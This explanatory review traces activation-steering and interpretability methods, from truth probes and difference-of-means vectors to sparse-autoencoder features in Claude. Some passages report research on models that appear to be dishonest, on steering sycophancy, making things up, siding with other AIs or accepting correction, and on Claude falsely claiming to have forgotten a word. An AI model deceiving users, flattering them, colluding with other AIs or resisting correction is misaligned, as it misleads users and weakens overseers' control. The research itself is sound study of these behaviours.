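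| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The top two rows have the same loss, so the method finds an axis but does not determine which end corresponds to "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever end gave the higher accuracy on the test set. This requires labels, though they describe a way to avoid using them in principle.

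The probe was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over ten datasets and five models. Asking the models directly, with a correction for bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels gave 83.7%. Much of the four-point gain over asking directly came from T5, where accuracy rose from 58.8% to 71.5%, while accuracy on RoBERTa fell.

Another test put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to encourage the model to give wrong answers too. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the activations can contain a better answer than the one the model gives, though the evidence comes from only one model.

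The main objection is that properties other than truth also reverse between a statement and its negation. If most people believe that an answer is "Yes", they disbelieve "No", so a probe for popular opinion could have a loss just as low as a probe for truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) argues more generally that arbitrary features can satisfy the same consistency conditions. Subtracting the averages does not solve this. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that it removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, the final "Yes" or "No", but the next most prominent difference need not be knowledge. High accuracy on questions with known answers does not show that a probe has found truth either, because popular opinion is usually right about those questions.

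### What each method needed

| Study | What the researchers supplied | What they could reuse | Work for each new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dathathri and colleagues | A word list or a trained classifier | The classifier, but no direction | 3 to 10 gradient steps per token |
| Subramani and colleagues | A target sentence, plus 100 labelled sentences per class for changes of style | An offset between two styles | Up to 500 gradient steps, then one addition |
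| Li and colleagues | The true board for each position | A non-linear probe | Gradient steps at several layers |
| Nanda and colleagues | The true board, relabelled by player | Three directions per square | One addition per layer |
| Burns and colleagues | Paired statements, and labels to choose the "true" end | One direction | None, as the output does not change |

Wehner and colleagues distinguish between computing a representation from a model's activations on chosen inputs and optimising one until the model produces the desired outputs. Computing it from inputs gives a labelled direction, which may have no effect on the output. Optimising a vector ensures that it has some effect, at least on the text it was fitted to, but it may not represent any concept.

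Subramani and colleagues computed the sentiment offset by optimising a vector for each sentence and then averaging the vectors within each labelled group. Difference-of-means steering, which followed in 2023, averages ordinary activations instead, so it needs no optimisation.

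## 2023–2026: directions computed from contrasting examples

*Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) treats contrasting pairs of inputs as the starting point for a whole family of steering methods. The basic recipe is to

1. collect n pairs of texts, in which one text shows the concept and the other shows its opposite or leaves it out
2. choose a layer and a token position, run the model on every text, and record the activations there, h⁺ for the text with the concept and h⁻ for its partner
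3. average the differences: v = (1/n) × sum of (h⁺ - h⁻)
4. replace h with h + αv at the chosen layer while the model processes new text.

The average of the differences equals the difference between the two averages, so pairing the texts differently wouldn't change v. Writing them in pairs still helps, because whatever both texts in a pair share cancels out.

The second coordinate of the toy nouns from the discussion of probe weights is their formality. The singulars (0, 1) and (2, 3) have the plurals (2, 1) and (4, 3), so v = (2, 0), and adding v changes only grammatical number. If the plurals came from more formal texts and were (6, 5) and (8, 7), v would be (6, 4), and adding it would also raise a noun's formality by 4.

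### Layer, position and strength

An early layer may not represent the concept yet, while a change at a late layer leaves the model few steps in which to use it. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues tried every layer of Llama 2 7B Chat and got the largest effects at and around layer 13 of 32. A vector recorded at layer 13 also worked when added at other layers, and even better at some earlier ones, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. They suggest that the model has already used the relevant information by then.

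Token position matters both when recording activations and when adding v. Researchers usually record activations at a token near the end of the text, because a token's activations can reflect only the text up to that point. When they add v at one position, the edit can affect later positions only through attention. Adding v at every new token repeats the edit, but Panickssery and colleagues note that this also limits how large each edit can be before the text gets worse.

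The strength α determines how far the activation moves. In the toy example, α = 1 turns the singular (2, 3) into its plural (4, 3). α = 0.5 moves it halfway, to (3, 3), and α = 3 moves it to (8, 3), far from any noun of that formality. A real model may behave unpredictably when an activation is unlike any it normally computes. The same α also moves the activation farther when v is longer, so values of α from different studies are not comparable.

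### Inference-time intervention: truth in 48 attention heads

Kenneth Li, who also led the Othello study, tried to make LLaMA-7B more truthful in this way (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023, *Inference-Time Intervention*). The examples came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Each question comes with several true and several false answers, which gave 5,918 labelled question-answer pairs.

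The researchers ran true and false answers through the model and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. For each head, they trained a linear probe to tell the two apart. Many probes did no better than guessing, but the best, on a head in layer 14, was right 83.3% of the time on answers left out of its training. They kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes.

For each of those heads, they took the average output for true answers minus the average for false ones and scaled it to length one. If θ is this direction and σ is the standard deviation of the head's output along it, the edit is

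x_new = x + ασθ

where x is the head's output. They chose α by trying different values and settled on 15 or 20, depending on the test. A shift of 15 standard deviations puts the head's output far outside its normal range along θ.

The edit takes almost no extra computation to run. A fixed matrix maps each head's output into the residual stream, so the shifts in one layer add up to a single constant vector, which researchers can store in the model's weights.

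Li and colleagues scored the results by multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, since a model that always replies "I have no comment" is perfectly truthful but uninformative. They used fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 to judge the answers. The table compares several directions, each at its best α. The last column shows how much the edit changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary web text, measured by KL divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes.

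| Direction | α | Truthful × informative | Truthful | Change on other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 30.5% | 31.6% | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2% | 32.3% | 0.02 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 5 | 33.4% | 34.7% | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8% | 36.3% | 0.06 |
| Difference of means | 20 | 42.3% | 45.1% | 0.27 |

The difference of means improved the score by almost 12 points, and the probe weights improved it by about 4. This fits the toy nouns, where the probe's weights classified perfectly but pointed the wrong way for an edit. The comparison isn't quite even, however, because the difference of means also disturbed the model's other predictions more than four times as much. Since σ depends on the direction, the same α can mean a larger step along one direction than along another. Li and colleagues say that the difference of means tolerates stronger edits, which is an advantage,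 but the table doesn't compare the two directions at equal side effects.

Shifting only the 48 chosen heads also worked better than shifting all of them, which gave a best score of 35.4%. A second probe, required to be perpendicular to the first, still did better than chance, so the information about truth is not all in one direction.

In a separate test where each method could use only 5% of the questions, the edit scored 43.5%. Putting sample questions and answers in the prompt scored 49.5%, and using both methods together scored 51.4%. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the edit doubled the score from 32.5% to 65.1%. On Vicuna, another such version, it raised the share of truthful answers from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the combined score for truthfulness and informativeness rose only from 51.5% to 74.0%. Dividing the combined score by the share of truthful answers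 shows that the share of informative answers fell from about 93% to about 84%.

The same shifts also improved multiple-choice accuracy on three sets of questions that were not used to choose the shifts. Accuracy rose by 4.7 points on Natural Questions, 1.5 on TriviaQA and 4.5 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. GPT-4 wrote the false answers for the first two tests to sound plausible, so those tests still resemble TruthfulQA in that respect.

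Li and colleagues trace the idea of changing activations back to Dathathri and colleagues, but they replaced the repeated gradient steps with shifts computed once, in advance. They also kept the linear probe, but their final method uses it to choose the attention heads and no longer takes the direction from its weights.

### Activation addition: a single pair of prompts

Hundreds of labelled answers may not be necessary. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, computed a vector from just two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They call the method activation addition:

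1. Pad the shorter prompt with spaces, so that both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the residual stream at the input to a chosen layer, at every position.
3. Subtract one set of activations from the other, position by position, and multiply the result by a coefficient c.
4. Run the model on the user's prompt, add the result to the first positions at the same layer, and let the model continue.

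If the two prompts have three tokens each, the method changes three positions, and the change affects the text the model writes afterwards only through attention. In one example, GPT-2 XL normally continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the vector for "Love" minus "Hate", it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

The examples in the paper are stronger than typical results. Turner and colleagues tried different prompts until they found pairs that worked, and for each example they chose the most compelling of three pairs of outputs. They also list failures. Adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" left the output just as hostile. A vector about weddings with c = 100 produced broken sentences, and one meant to make the model shout after the word "goose" produced nonsense.

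They computed a vector by subtracting GPT-2 XL's activations for a space from its activations for the word "weddings", added it at layer 16, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Perplexity fell by 12.5% on sentences from documents about weddings and hardly changed on other sentences. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence instead lowered perplexity by 11% on the wedding-related ones but raised it by 13% on the rest, so the vector did more than insert a word. When they tried other layers, the effect was largest at layer 6, where over 90% of the model's outputs mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without the vector.

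In another test, the vector for "Anger" minus "Calm" made the output angry when it was recorded and added at layer 20. The same difference taken from the word embeddings had little effect when added at layer 20. The layers in between must therefore turn the words into something more useful for steering.

A later version of the paper adds tests on two larger models, OPT and Llama 3. The task was to continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment. The table shows how often the models did so, and how unlikely the text was under another language model (higher means less fluent).

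| Model | Change | Success, unsteered | Success, steered | Disfluency, unsteered | Disfluency, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Negative to positive | 44.5% | 56.4% | 9.4 | 21.0 |
| OPT | Positive to negative | 17.5% | 43.2% | 9.0 | 24.2 |
| Llama 3 | Negative to positive | 41.7% | 66.9% | 6.1 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3 | Positive to negative | 13.8% | 26.8% | 5.8 | 8.6 |

Turner and colleagues report the best result so far for turning negative reviews positive, but they got it with Llama 3, while the strongest competing method used the older OPT. On OPT, the competing method succeeded 62.4% of the time and activation addition 56.4%, though the competing method's text was about three times as disfluent. The same vector reduced toxic output only modestly, lowering an automatic toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 on OPT and from 0.114 to 0.108 on Llama 3.

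They tested side effects with nearly 30,000 factual sentences and found almost no change in how often GPT-2 XL predicted the right word. But they used the wedding vector with c = 1 for this test, and many of their other vectors had coefficients of 10 or more.

Turner and colleagues took the idea of a steering vector from Subramani and colleagues, but computed it by subtraction, as in word-vector arithmetic, instead of searching for it with gradient descent. Unlike the search, subtraction doesn't guarantee that the vector produces the intended sentence, as the goose example shows.

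### Representation engineering: reading before control

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) divided the work into "reading", which finds a direction for a concept, and "control", which uses that direction to change the model. They separated the two because a direction that reads a concept well may not control it well.

"Representation Engineering" (2023) finds a direction for a concept by putting each text into a template that asks about the concept, such as "The amount of truthfulness is", and recording the activation at the last token. For a behaviour such as honesty, it instructs the model to be honest or dishonest and records the activations throughout the response. In both cases, it then pairs up the activations, subtracts one from the other in each pair, and usually applies principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the differences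 vary most. Between 5 and 128 texts are typically enough.

For behaviours, they reverse the sign of every other difference before applying PCA. Suppose two differences between honest and dishonest activations are (2, 0.5) and (2, -0.5). Both point mainly along the first coordinate, but they vary only along the second, so PCA would choose the second. Reversing the second difference gives (-2, 0.5). The two now vary only along the first coordinate, so PCA finds the honesty direction. The mean of the original differences, (2, 0), gives the same direction with less computation.

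PCA doesn't require labels showing which text in each pair is honest. It also doesn't identify which end of its direction means "honest", so researchers need a few labelled examples to determine that, as they do with contrast-consistent search.

For control, Zou and colleagues use three operations on an activation R and a vector v:

- R + v or R - v, which pushes every activation the same way
- R + sign(R · v)v, which pushes an activation further towards whichever side it is already on
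- projecting v out of R.

If v has length one and the projections of two activations onto v are 2.6 and -1, the second operation moves them to 3.6 and -2. It is useful for strengthening the model's existing judgement instead of always pushing it in one direction.

They tested both reading and control on the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA. To test reading, they chose the answer whose activations had the highest projection on a truthfulness direction. To test control, they changed the activations and let the model choose.

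| Method | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 2 13B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Variant of activation addition | 33.7% | 38.8% |
| Fixed vector from PCA | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| New vector for every input | 47.9% | 54.0% |
| Small trained matrices | 42.3% | 47.5% |
| Reading only, with three sets of examples | 55.0–58.9% | 49.6–54.2% |

Fixed vectors helped a little. Computing a new vector for every input helped much more, but it took more than three times the computation because the model had to run on each input with an instruction to be truthful and again with an instruction to be untruthful. Unlike these vector methods, the method in the fifth row requires training. It trains small add-on matrices to imitate the change, which avoids the extra computation.

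Zou and colleagues infer from the gap between the reading scores and the models' ordinary answers that the models often know the truth and are being dishonest. The reading scores are fairly good evidence that the direction tracks truth rather than popular opinion, because TruthfulQA targets questions that many people get wrong. But a model may not use all the information in its activations, so calling the models dishonest goes beyond the evidence. The gains from steering are some evidence that the models could use this information.

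A smaller experiment compared ways of computing a direction for utility, meaning how desirable a situation is. It tested how well each direction predicted utility, how well it steered the model, and how much accuracy fell after projecting it out. Logistic regression, a standard linear probe, predicted utility best but hardly changed the model's output. The difference of means performed best overall across the three tests, although PCA was the paper's default.

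Zou and colleagues say their work builds on probes, contrast-consistent search, activation addition, and Elazar and colleagues' removal of probe directions. Their method mostly does without the labels that supervised probes need. They also chose not to explain behaviour through individual neurons and their connections, because they expected that to be too laborious for concepts as broad as honesty.

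### Contrastive activation addition: pairs that differ by one letter

Panickssery and colleagues combined the simple subtraction of activation addition with a larger set of examples. Their pairs are multiple-choice questions with an answer already filled in. One question, for instance, asks the model whether it consents to a change in how it speaks, and the options are (A) yes and (B) no. The two texts are identical up to the final letter, so they differ by one token. For a question p with the answer c⁺ that matches a behaviour and the answer c⁻ that doesn't, the vector is

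v = average over all questions of [a(p, c⁺) - a(p, c⁻)]

where a is the activation at the answer letter. A single letter can represent a whole attitude because the model has read both options by then. When the researchers let the model continue after a given letter, it typically went on to justify that answer.

Each difference also includes the effect of the letter itself. If A and B match the behaviour equally often, this effect is added in half of the differences and subtracted in the other half, so it cancels in the average. If A were the match in 60% of the questions, a fifth of the effect would remain in v. Using more questions wouldn't correct this imbalance, but it does reduce the random variation between questions. If that variation is independent from one question to the next, averaging 400 pairs leaves it about a twentieth as large as in a single pair.

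They made vectors for seven behaviours from 290 to 1,000 questions each, scaled them to the same length, and added them at every position after the user's prompt. The table shows five of the behaviours in Llama 2 13B Chat. Each number is the average probability, over 50 new questions, of the answer that matches the behaviour, with the vector multiplied by -1, 0 or 1. In the last two columns, the model was also given a written instruction to show the behaviour.

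| Behaviour | -1 | 0 | 1 | Instruction, 0 | Instruction, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting correction | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Making things up | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Preferring rewards now | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Siding with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

For the first four behaviours, the vector and the instruction together had a larger effect than either alone. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, was an exception because both adding and subtracting its vector lowered the probability. In open-ended answers from the smaller 7B model, the same kind of vector worked in both directions, but the effect was small. Adding it raised GPT-4's rating of the answers' sycophancy from 0.58 to 1.26 out of 10, and subtracting it lowered the rating to 0.26.

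Panickssery and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7B model on the same questions. In open-ended answers, this increased five of the seven behaviours more than the vector did. For sycophancy, training that should have raised the rating lowered it to zero. Fine-tuning took about ten minutes on two graphics processors, while computing a vector took under five minutes on one. The researchers say they didn't tune the training settings, so fine-tuning could probably do better.

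To measure side effects, the researchers gave the 13B model 570 MMLU questions with two options each. The average probability of the right answer was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. Subtracting the vector for making things up lowered it from 0.63 to 0.57. Since guessing would give 0.50, the model lost nearly half of its margin over guessing, a substantial loss for a change intended to make it more accurate. The researchers nevertheless conclude that steering has no significant effect on the model's abilities. Larger multipliers also made open-ended answers noticeably worse, so they limited the range of multipliers they used.

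The vectors can also be used to read activations. In an answer about whether to have a small cake now or a larger one later, activations at the words "just a small one now" projected positively onto the vector for preferring immediate rewards, and those where the model chose to wait projected negatively. Vectors from the base Llama 2 model also steered the version trained as a chat assistant, especially between layers 10 and 15, which suggests that the chat training left these directions largely intact.

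Panickssery and colleagues describe how their method differs from the three before it. They used hundreds of contrasting pairs where activation addition used one, because a single pair gives a noisy vector that doesn't work consistently. They took the same difference of means as Li and colleagues but applied it to the residual stream, so they didn't have to search for attention heads. They replaced Zou and colleagues' instructions with texts that differ by a single token. The resulting four-step recipe uses no probe, PCA or gradient.

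### Character traits and emotions

Two of the seven sets of questions in that study came from GPT-4. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic automated more of the process for character traits, such as sycophancy, and called the resulting directions persona vectors. A language model writes opposing instructions and suitable questions from a description of the trait. The vector is the average activation over responses that show the trait minus the average over responses that don't. This makes it easy to produce a vector for a new trait, but any recurring pattern in the instructions the model writes can also end up in the vector.

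Researchers have also moved from pairs of opposites to larger sets of concepts. In 2023, Zou and colleagues looked for six emotions in Llama 2 13B Chat, using more than 1,200 short scenarios that GPT-4 had written without naming the emotion. Without this precaution, a vector for sadness could be a vector for the word "sad". The activations gradually formed a separate cluster for each emotion over successive layers, and some scenarios that mixed happiness with sadness formed their own clusters. Adding an emotion's vector changed the tone of the model's replies.

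In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud". According to Anthropic, its researchers asked the model to write short stories whose characters experience each emotion. They then fed the stories back through the model and recorded its activations to find a characteristic pattern, or "emotion vector", for each emotion.

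Few of these concepts have an exact opposite, so the choice of comparison is less obvious than with love and hate. One natural solution is to subtract the average over all the emotions. This removes whatever the stories have in common, such as the fact that they are stories, but not plots or settings that tend to go with one emotion, such as funerals with grief. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore tested whether the vectors tracked anything real by running them over a large and varied collection of other documents.

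Anthropic tried to explain why language models sometimes appear to react emotionally. It compares the model to an actor whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance. It reports that the model's representations of its assistant character's emotional reactions affect its behaviour. It calls these "functional emotions", whether or not they correspond to any feelings.

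## 2022–2026: features found without labels

A probe or a difference of means can only find a direction for a concept that a researcher has thought to look for. The first linear probes on Othello-GPT failed because the researchers had labelled the discs by colour instead of by player. Looking at single neurons doesn't require labels, but few neurons have as clear a meaning as the sentiment neuron. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In a well-known vision network, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

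### More features than dimensions

A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not fully perpendicular. In two dimensions, for example, a network can store three features at angles of 120 degrees:

W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (-0.5, 0.87), W₃ = (-0.5, -0.87)

The activation is the sum of the directions of the features present. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. If only feature 1 is present, the readings are 1, -0.5 and -0.5. The last two are false readings, known as interference. The network can remove them with a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged.

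| Features present | Activation | Readings | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, -0.5, -0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, -1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The readings are perfect when one feature is present, too low when two are, and useless when all three are. This is tolerable if features are sparse, meaning that each one is usually absent. Suppose each feature is present 1% of the time, independently of the others. Then 99% of the inputs that contain any feature contain only one, and the average squared error, summed over the three features, is 0.00015. If the network instead stored features 1 and 2 at right angles and ignored feature 3, the error would be 0.01. But if each feature were present half of the time, superposition would give an error of 0.56, compared with 0.5 for ignoring feature 3.

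Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that networks learn this kind of arrangement in training. Their networks compressed a list of features x into a shorter vector h and then tried to recover the list:

h = Wx, and x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training minimised the squared error for each feature, weighted by the feature's importance. With five features and two dimensions, the number of features stored and their arrangement depended on sparsity. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so each feature produces a false reading of 0.31 on its neighbours. A negative constant in b can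 push this reading below zero, and the ReLU then sets it to zero.

The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Still, Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, which makes them weaker evidence for it. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model predicts that context's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires in two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron with two meanings, although this model has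 no superposition.

If features overlap, steering one will disturb others. Suppose only feature 2 is present in the example with three directions, and we add 2W₁ to turn up feature 1. The reading for feature 2 falls from 1 to 0. Overlaps in a real residual stream can be much smaller, but a large steering step increases their effect.

### Learning a dictionary of directions

If each activation is a sum of a few directions from a large set, it may be possible to recover the whole set from the activations alone. A sparse autoencoder attempts this with a small network that has one hidden unit for every feature. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, define it in two steps. The encoder computes how active each feature is, and the decoder uses these numbers to reconstruct the activation h:

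- fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h + cᵢ)
- ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The vectors dᵢ are the dictionary of feature directions. Researchers freeze the language model, record a large number of its activations, and train the autoencoder to minimise the average of

loss = |h - ĥ|² + λ(f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + …)

The first term penalises poor reconstructions. The second penalises feature activity, so the autoencoder learns to reconstruct each activation from few features. Without the factor |dᵢ|, the autoencoder could lower the second penalty by making fᵢ small and dᵢ long.

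As a side effect, the penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate how active features are. Suppose h is exactly d₁, which has length one, b is zero, and λ is 0.1. A perfect reconstruction needs f₁ = 1, but the loss (1 - f₁)² + 0.1f₁ is lowest at f₁ = 0.95. Templeton and colleagues believe this shrinkage significantly harms the results.

Training produces directions without names. To name a feature, researchers run the autoencoder over a large collection of text, find the passages where the feature is most active, and look for what they have in common. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used an automated version of this that OpenAI researchers had developed for neurons:

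1. A language model reads passages in which the feature is active and writes a description.
2. Using only the description, a language model predicts how active the feature will be at each token of other passages.
3. The correlation between the predicted and actual values is the feature's interpretability score.

The descriptions of the first five features in one of the dictionaries were scored on how well they predicted the features' activations, and received 0.33, -0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The description that scored 0.55 was "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'". The one with the negative score, "actions performed by a subject or object", gave misleading predictions.

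### From small models to Claude

Cunningham and colleagues mainly studied Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small models whose residual streams have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. For one comparison, they used dictionaries with twice as many features as the stream has dimensions and scored 150 features from each method. The autoencoder's features scored higher on average than single coordinates, random directions and directions from PCA. This advantage shrank in later layers. By layer 4, independent component analysis did about as well, and in the final layer the autoencoder was barely better than the alternatives. The researchers note that later features may be more complex, and that the scoring method can't use a feature's effect on the output.

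They also found a feature that was active on apostrophes. Removing it mainly lowered the score of "s" as the next token. Two other features were active on apostrophes in different contexts, such as "I'll" and "don't".

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activations recorded from a one-layer transformer with 512 feed-forward neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they focused on one with 4,096. One of its features responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens where the feature was active, and 98% of those where its activation exceeded 5. No single neuron responded specifically to Arabic script, and the neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

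This result came a year after the experiments with toy networks and was good evidence that the method could find features that were not visible in single neurons. But the researchers chose the Arabic feature partly because it was easy to check, since Arabic script has a known set of characters.

Templeton and colleagues then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic had released in March 2024. They trained three dictionaries on the residual stream at the middle layer. In each, on average, fewer than 300 features were active per token.

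| Features in the dictionary | Inactive over 10 million tokens | Features left | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

In a comparison of features with neurons, Claude 3 Opus described 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then used the descriptions to predict their activity on new text. The features were significantly more interpretable on average. Most features were also not just copies of neurons, since for 82% of those checked, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

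### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

One of the 34 million features was most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to mentions in other languages and to pictures of the bridge, even though the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text. When they fixed the feature at ten times its highest normal activation, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes a demonstration based on the same change, which the company briefly made available.

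The demonstration is limited evidence about what the feature does in the unmodified model, where it never gets close to that strength. Another feature provides a more informative test. It was active on a misspelled variable name in Python and on similar mistakes in two other programming languages, but not on a spelling mistake in ordinary English. When Templeton and colleagues fixed it at a high value, the model produced an error message for correct code. When they fixed it at a strongly negative value, the model responded to code with a real error by giving the answer that the corrected code would have produced. If the feature only made the model mention errors, that could explain the first result but not the second. The researchers selected these examples and didn't report how often such edits work.

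Naming a feature after the texts that activate it most can also mislead. According to *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, names such as "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" give "a false sense of security", because the feature is usually active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that weak activations are less specific, and that this feature responds weakly to other landmarks and similar bridges. They argue that strong activations matter most because they have the largest effect on the output. That defence works for steering, where the researcher sets the strength, but less well for detecting a concept in new text, where most detections could be false positives from weak activations.

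### Steering with a dictionary direction

To steer with feature i, a researcher picks a target activation t and moves the feature from its current activation to the target:

h_new = h + (t - fᵢ)dᵢ

Researchers call this clamping. If the feature is inactive, fᵢ is 0 and the formula adds t times dᵢ, as an ordinary steering vector with strength t would. If the feature is already at 3 and the target is 50, the formula adds only 47dᵢ. An ordinary steering vector with strength 50 would still add 50dᵢ, so the feature would end up above the target wherever it was already active.

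The steering vector is the decoder direction dᵢ, because that is what the feature contributes to the reconstruction. The encoder weights eᵢ detect the feature, and they may point in a different direction to ignore overlapping features. A probe's weights differ from a difference of means in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues forced eᵢ and dᵢ to be equal. Bricken and colleagues trained them separately, as did Templeton and colleagues.

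A direction built from labelled examples can pick up unintended differences between the two sets of texts. A dictionary direction comes from patterns that recur across a very large sample of activations, so it doesn't depend on a small set of examples. But researchers can't control which concepts end up in the dictionary, and training doesn't guarantee that a feature affects the model's output.

A dictionary can also contain features for concepts that nobody would have thought to label. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word, which it can't do, and Claude claimed that it had. A feature for internal conflict was active just before this answer. When they fixed that feature at twice its highest normal activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget it.

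Once the dictionary exists, finding a feature like this takes only one or a few prompts. In a few cases, Templeton and colleagues also made steering vectors from the positive and negative examples they had used to find a feature, subtracting the negative examples' activations from the positive examples'. These vectors mostly failed, even where steering with the feature worked. This isn't a fair test of contrastive activation addition, which uses hundreds of pairs, and they limit their conclusion to cases with few examples.

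With enough labelled examples, steering can work better without an autoencoder. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), discusses a test by Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) of ways to make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. An ordinary difference of means scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while a difference of means computed from autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap.

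### Features that split or absorb others

In the table, Claude's larger dictionaries have more features for San Francisco. Researchers call this feature splitting. The size of the dictionary therefore partly determines what counts as one feature. Someone steering towards San Francisco with the largest dictionary may have to choose one of the narrower features or combine several.

Absorption is harder to notice, because a general feature has gaps that aren't apparent from its label. Training can favour absorption because it can lower the penalty in the loss function. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "lion" with perpendicular directions a and l, both of length one, and texts about lions have the activation a + l. If the autoencoder's dictionary contains a and l, both features are active on a text about lions, and the penalty is λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. The autoencoder could instead replace l with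 the longer direction a + l, and leave the "animal" feature off whenever the text is about lions. The reconstruction is just as good, and the penalty is only λ|a + l|, or about 1.41λ.

The second dictionary has a lower loss, so training tends to produce it. Its "animal" feature is active for every animal except lions. A researcher who monitors that feature would miss the lions, and setting it to zero would not remove the animal direction from the activations for lions. As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, an inactive feature doesn't show that the information is absent.

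Some newer autoencoders are meant to address this by organising features at several levels, for example by nesting small dictionaries inside larger ones or using gates to connect general features to specific ones. Others are meant to find groups of directions instead of single ones, which might suit concepts such as the days of the week. These designs change which features a researcher finds, but Lamsiyah and colleagues stress that their value still depends on whether they capture the distinction under study.

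### What the reconstruction leaves out

Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in Claude's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. If a researcher replaces an activation h with an edited version of its reconstruction ĥ, the model also loses the unexplained part, which alone may change the output. Adding the error, h - ĥ, back after the edit solves this. The clamping formula preserves the error automatically because it changes h rather than ĥ.

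That makes the edit cleaner, but it doesn't explain what is in the error. Claude could list every London borough, for example, yet the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Concepts that appeared more often in the training data were more likely to have their own features. They estimated that a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion active features. Finding all the features in every layer would take much more computing power than training the model, unless the methods improve a great deal.

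### How much depends on the autoencoder?

Shrinkage has been easier to fix than these gaps. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each feature, and TopK autoencoders keep only a fixed number, K, of the most active features. But these designs introduce new choices, such as the value of K. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a test by Chen and colleagues (2026) on artificial data built from 128 known directions. TopK recovered 98.4% of them with K = 20 but only 23.4% with K = 50. Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so researchers cannot directly check whether they have chosen badly.

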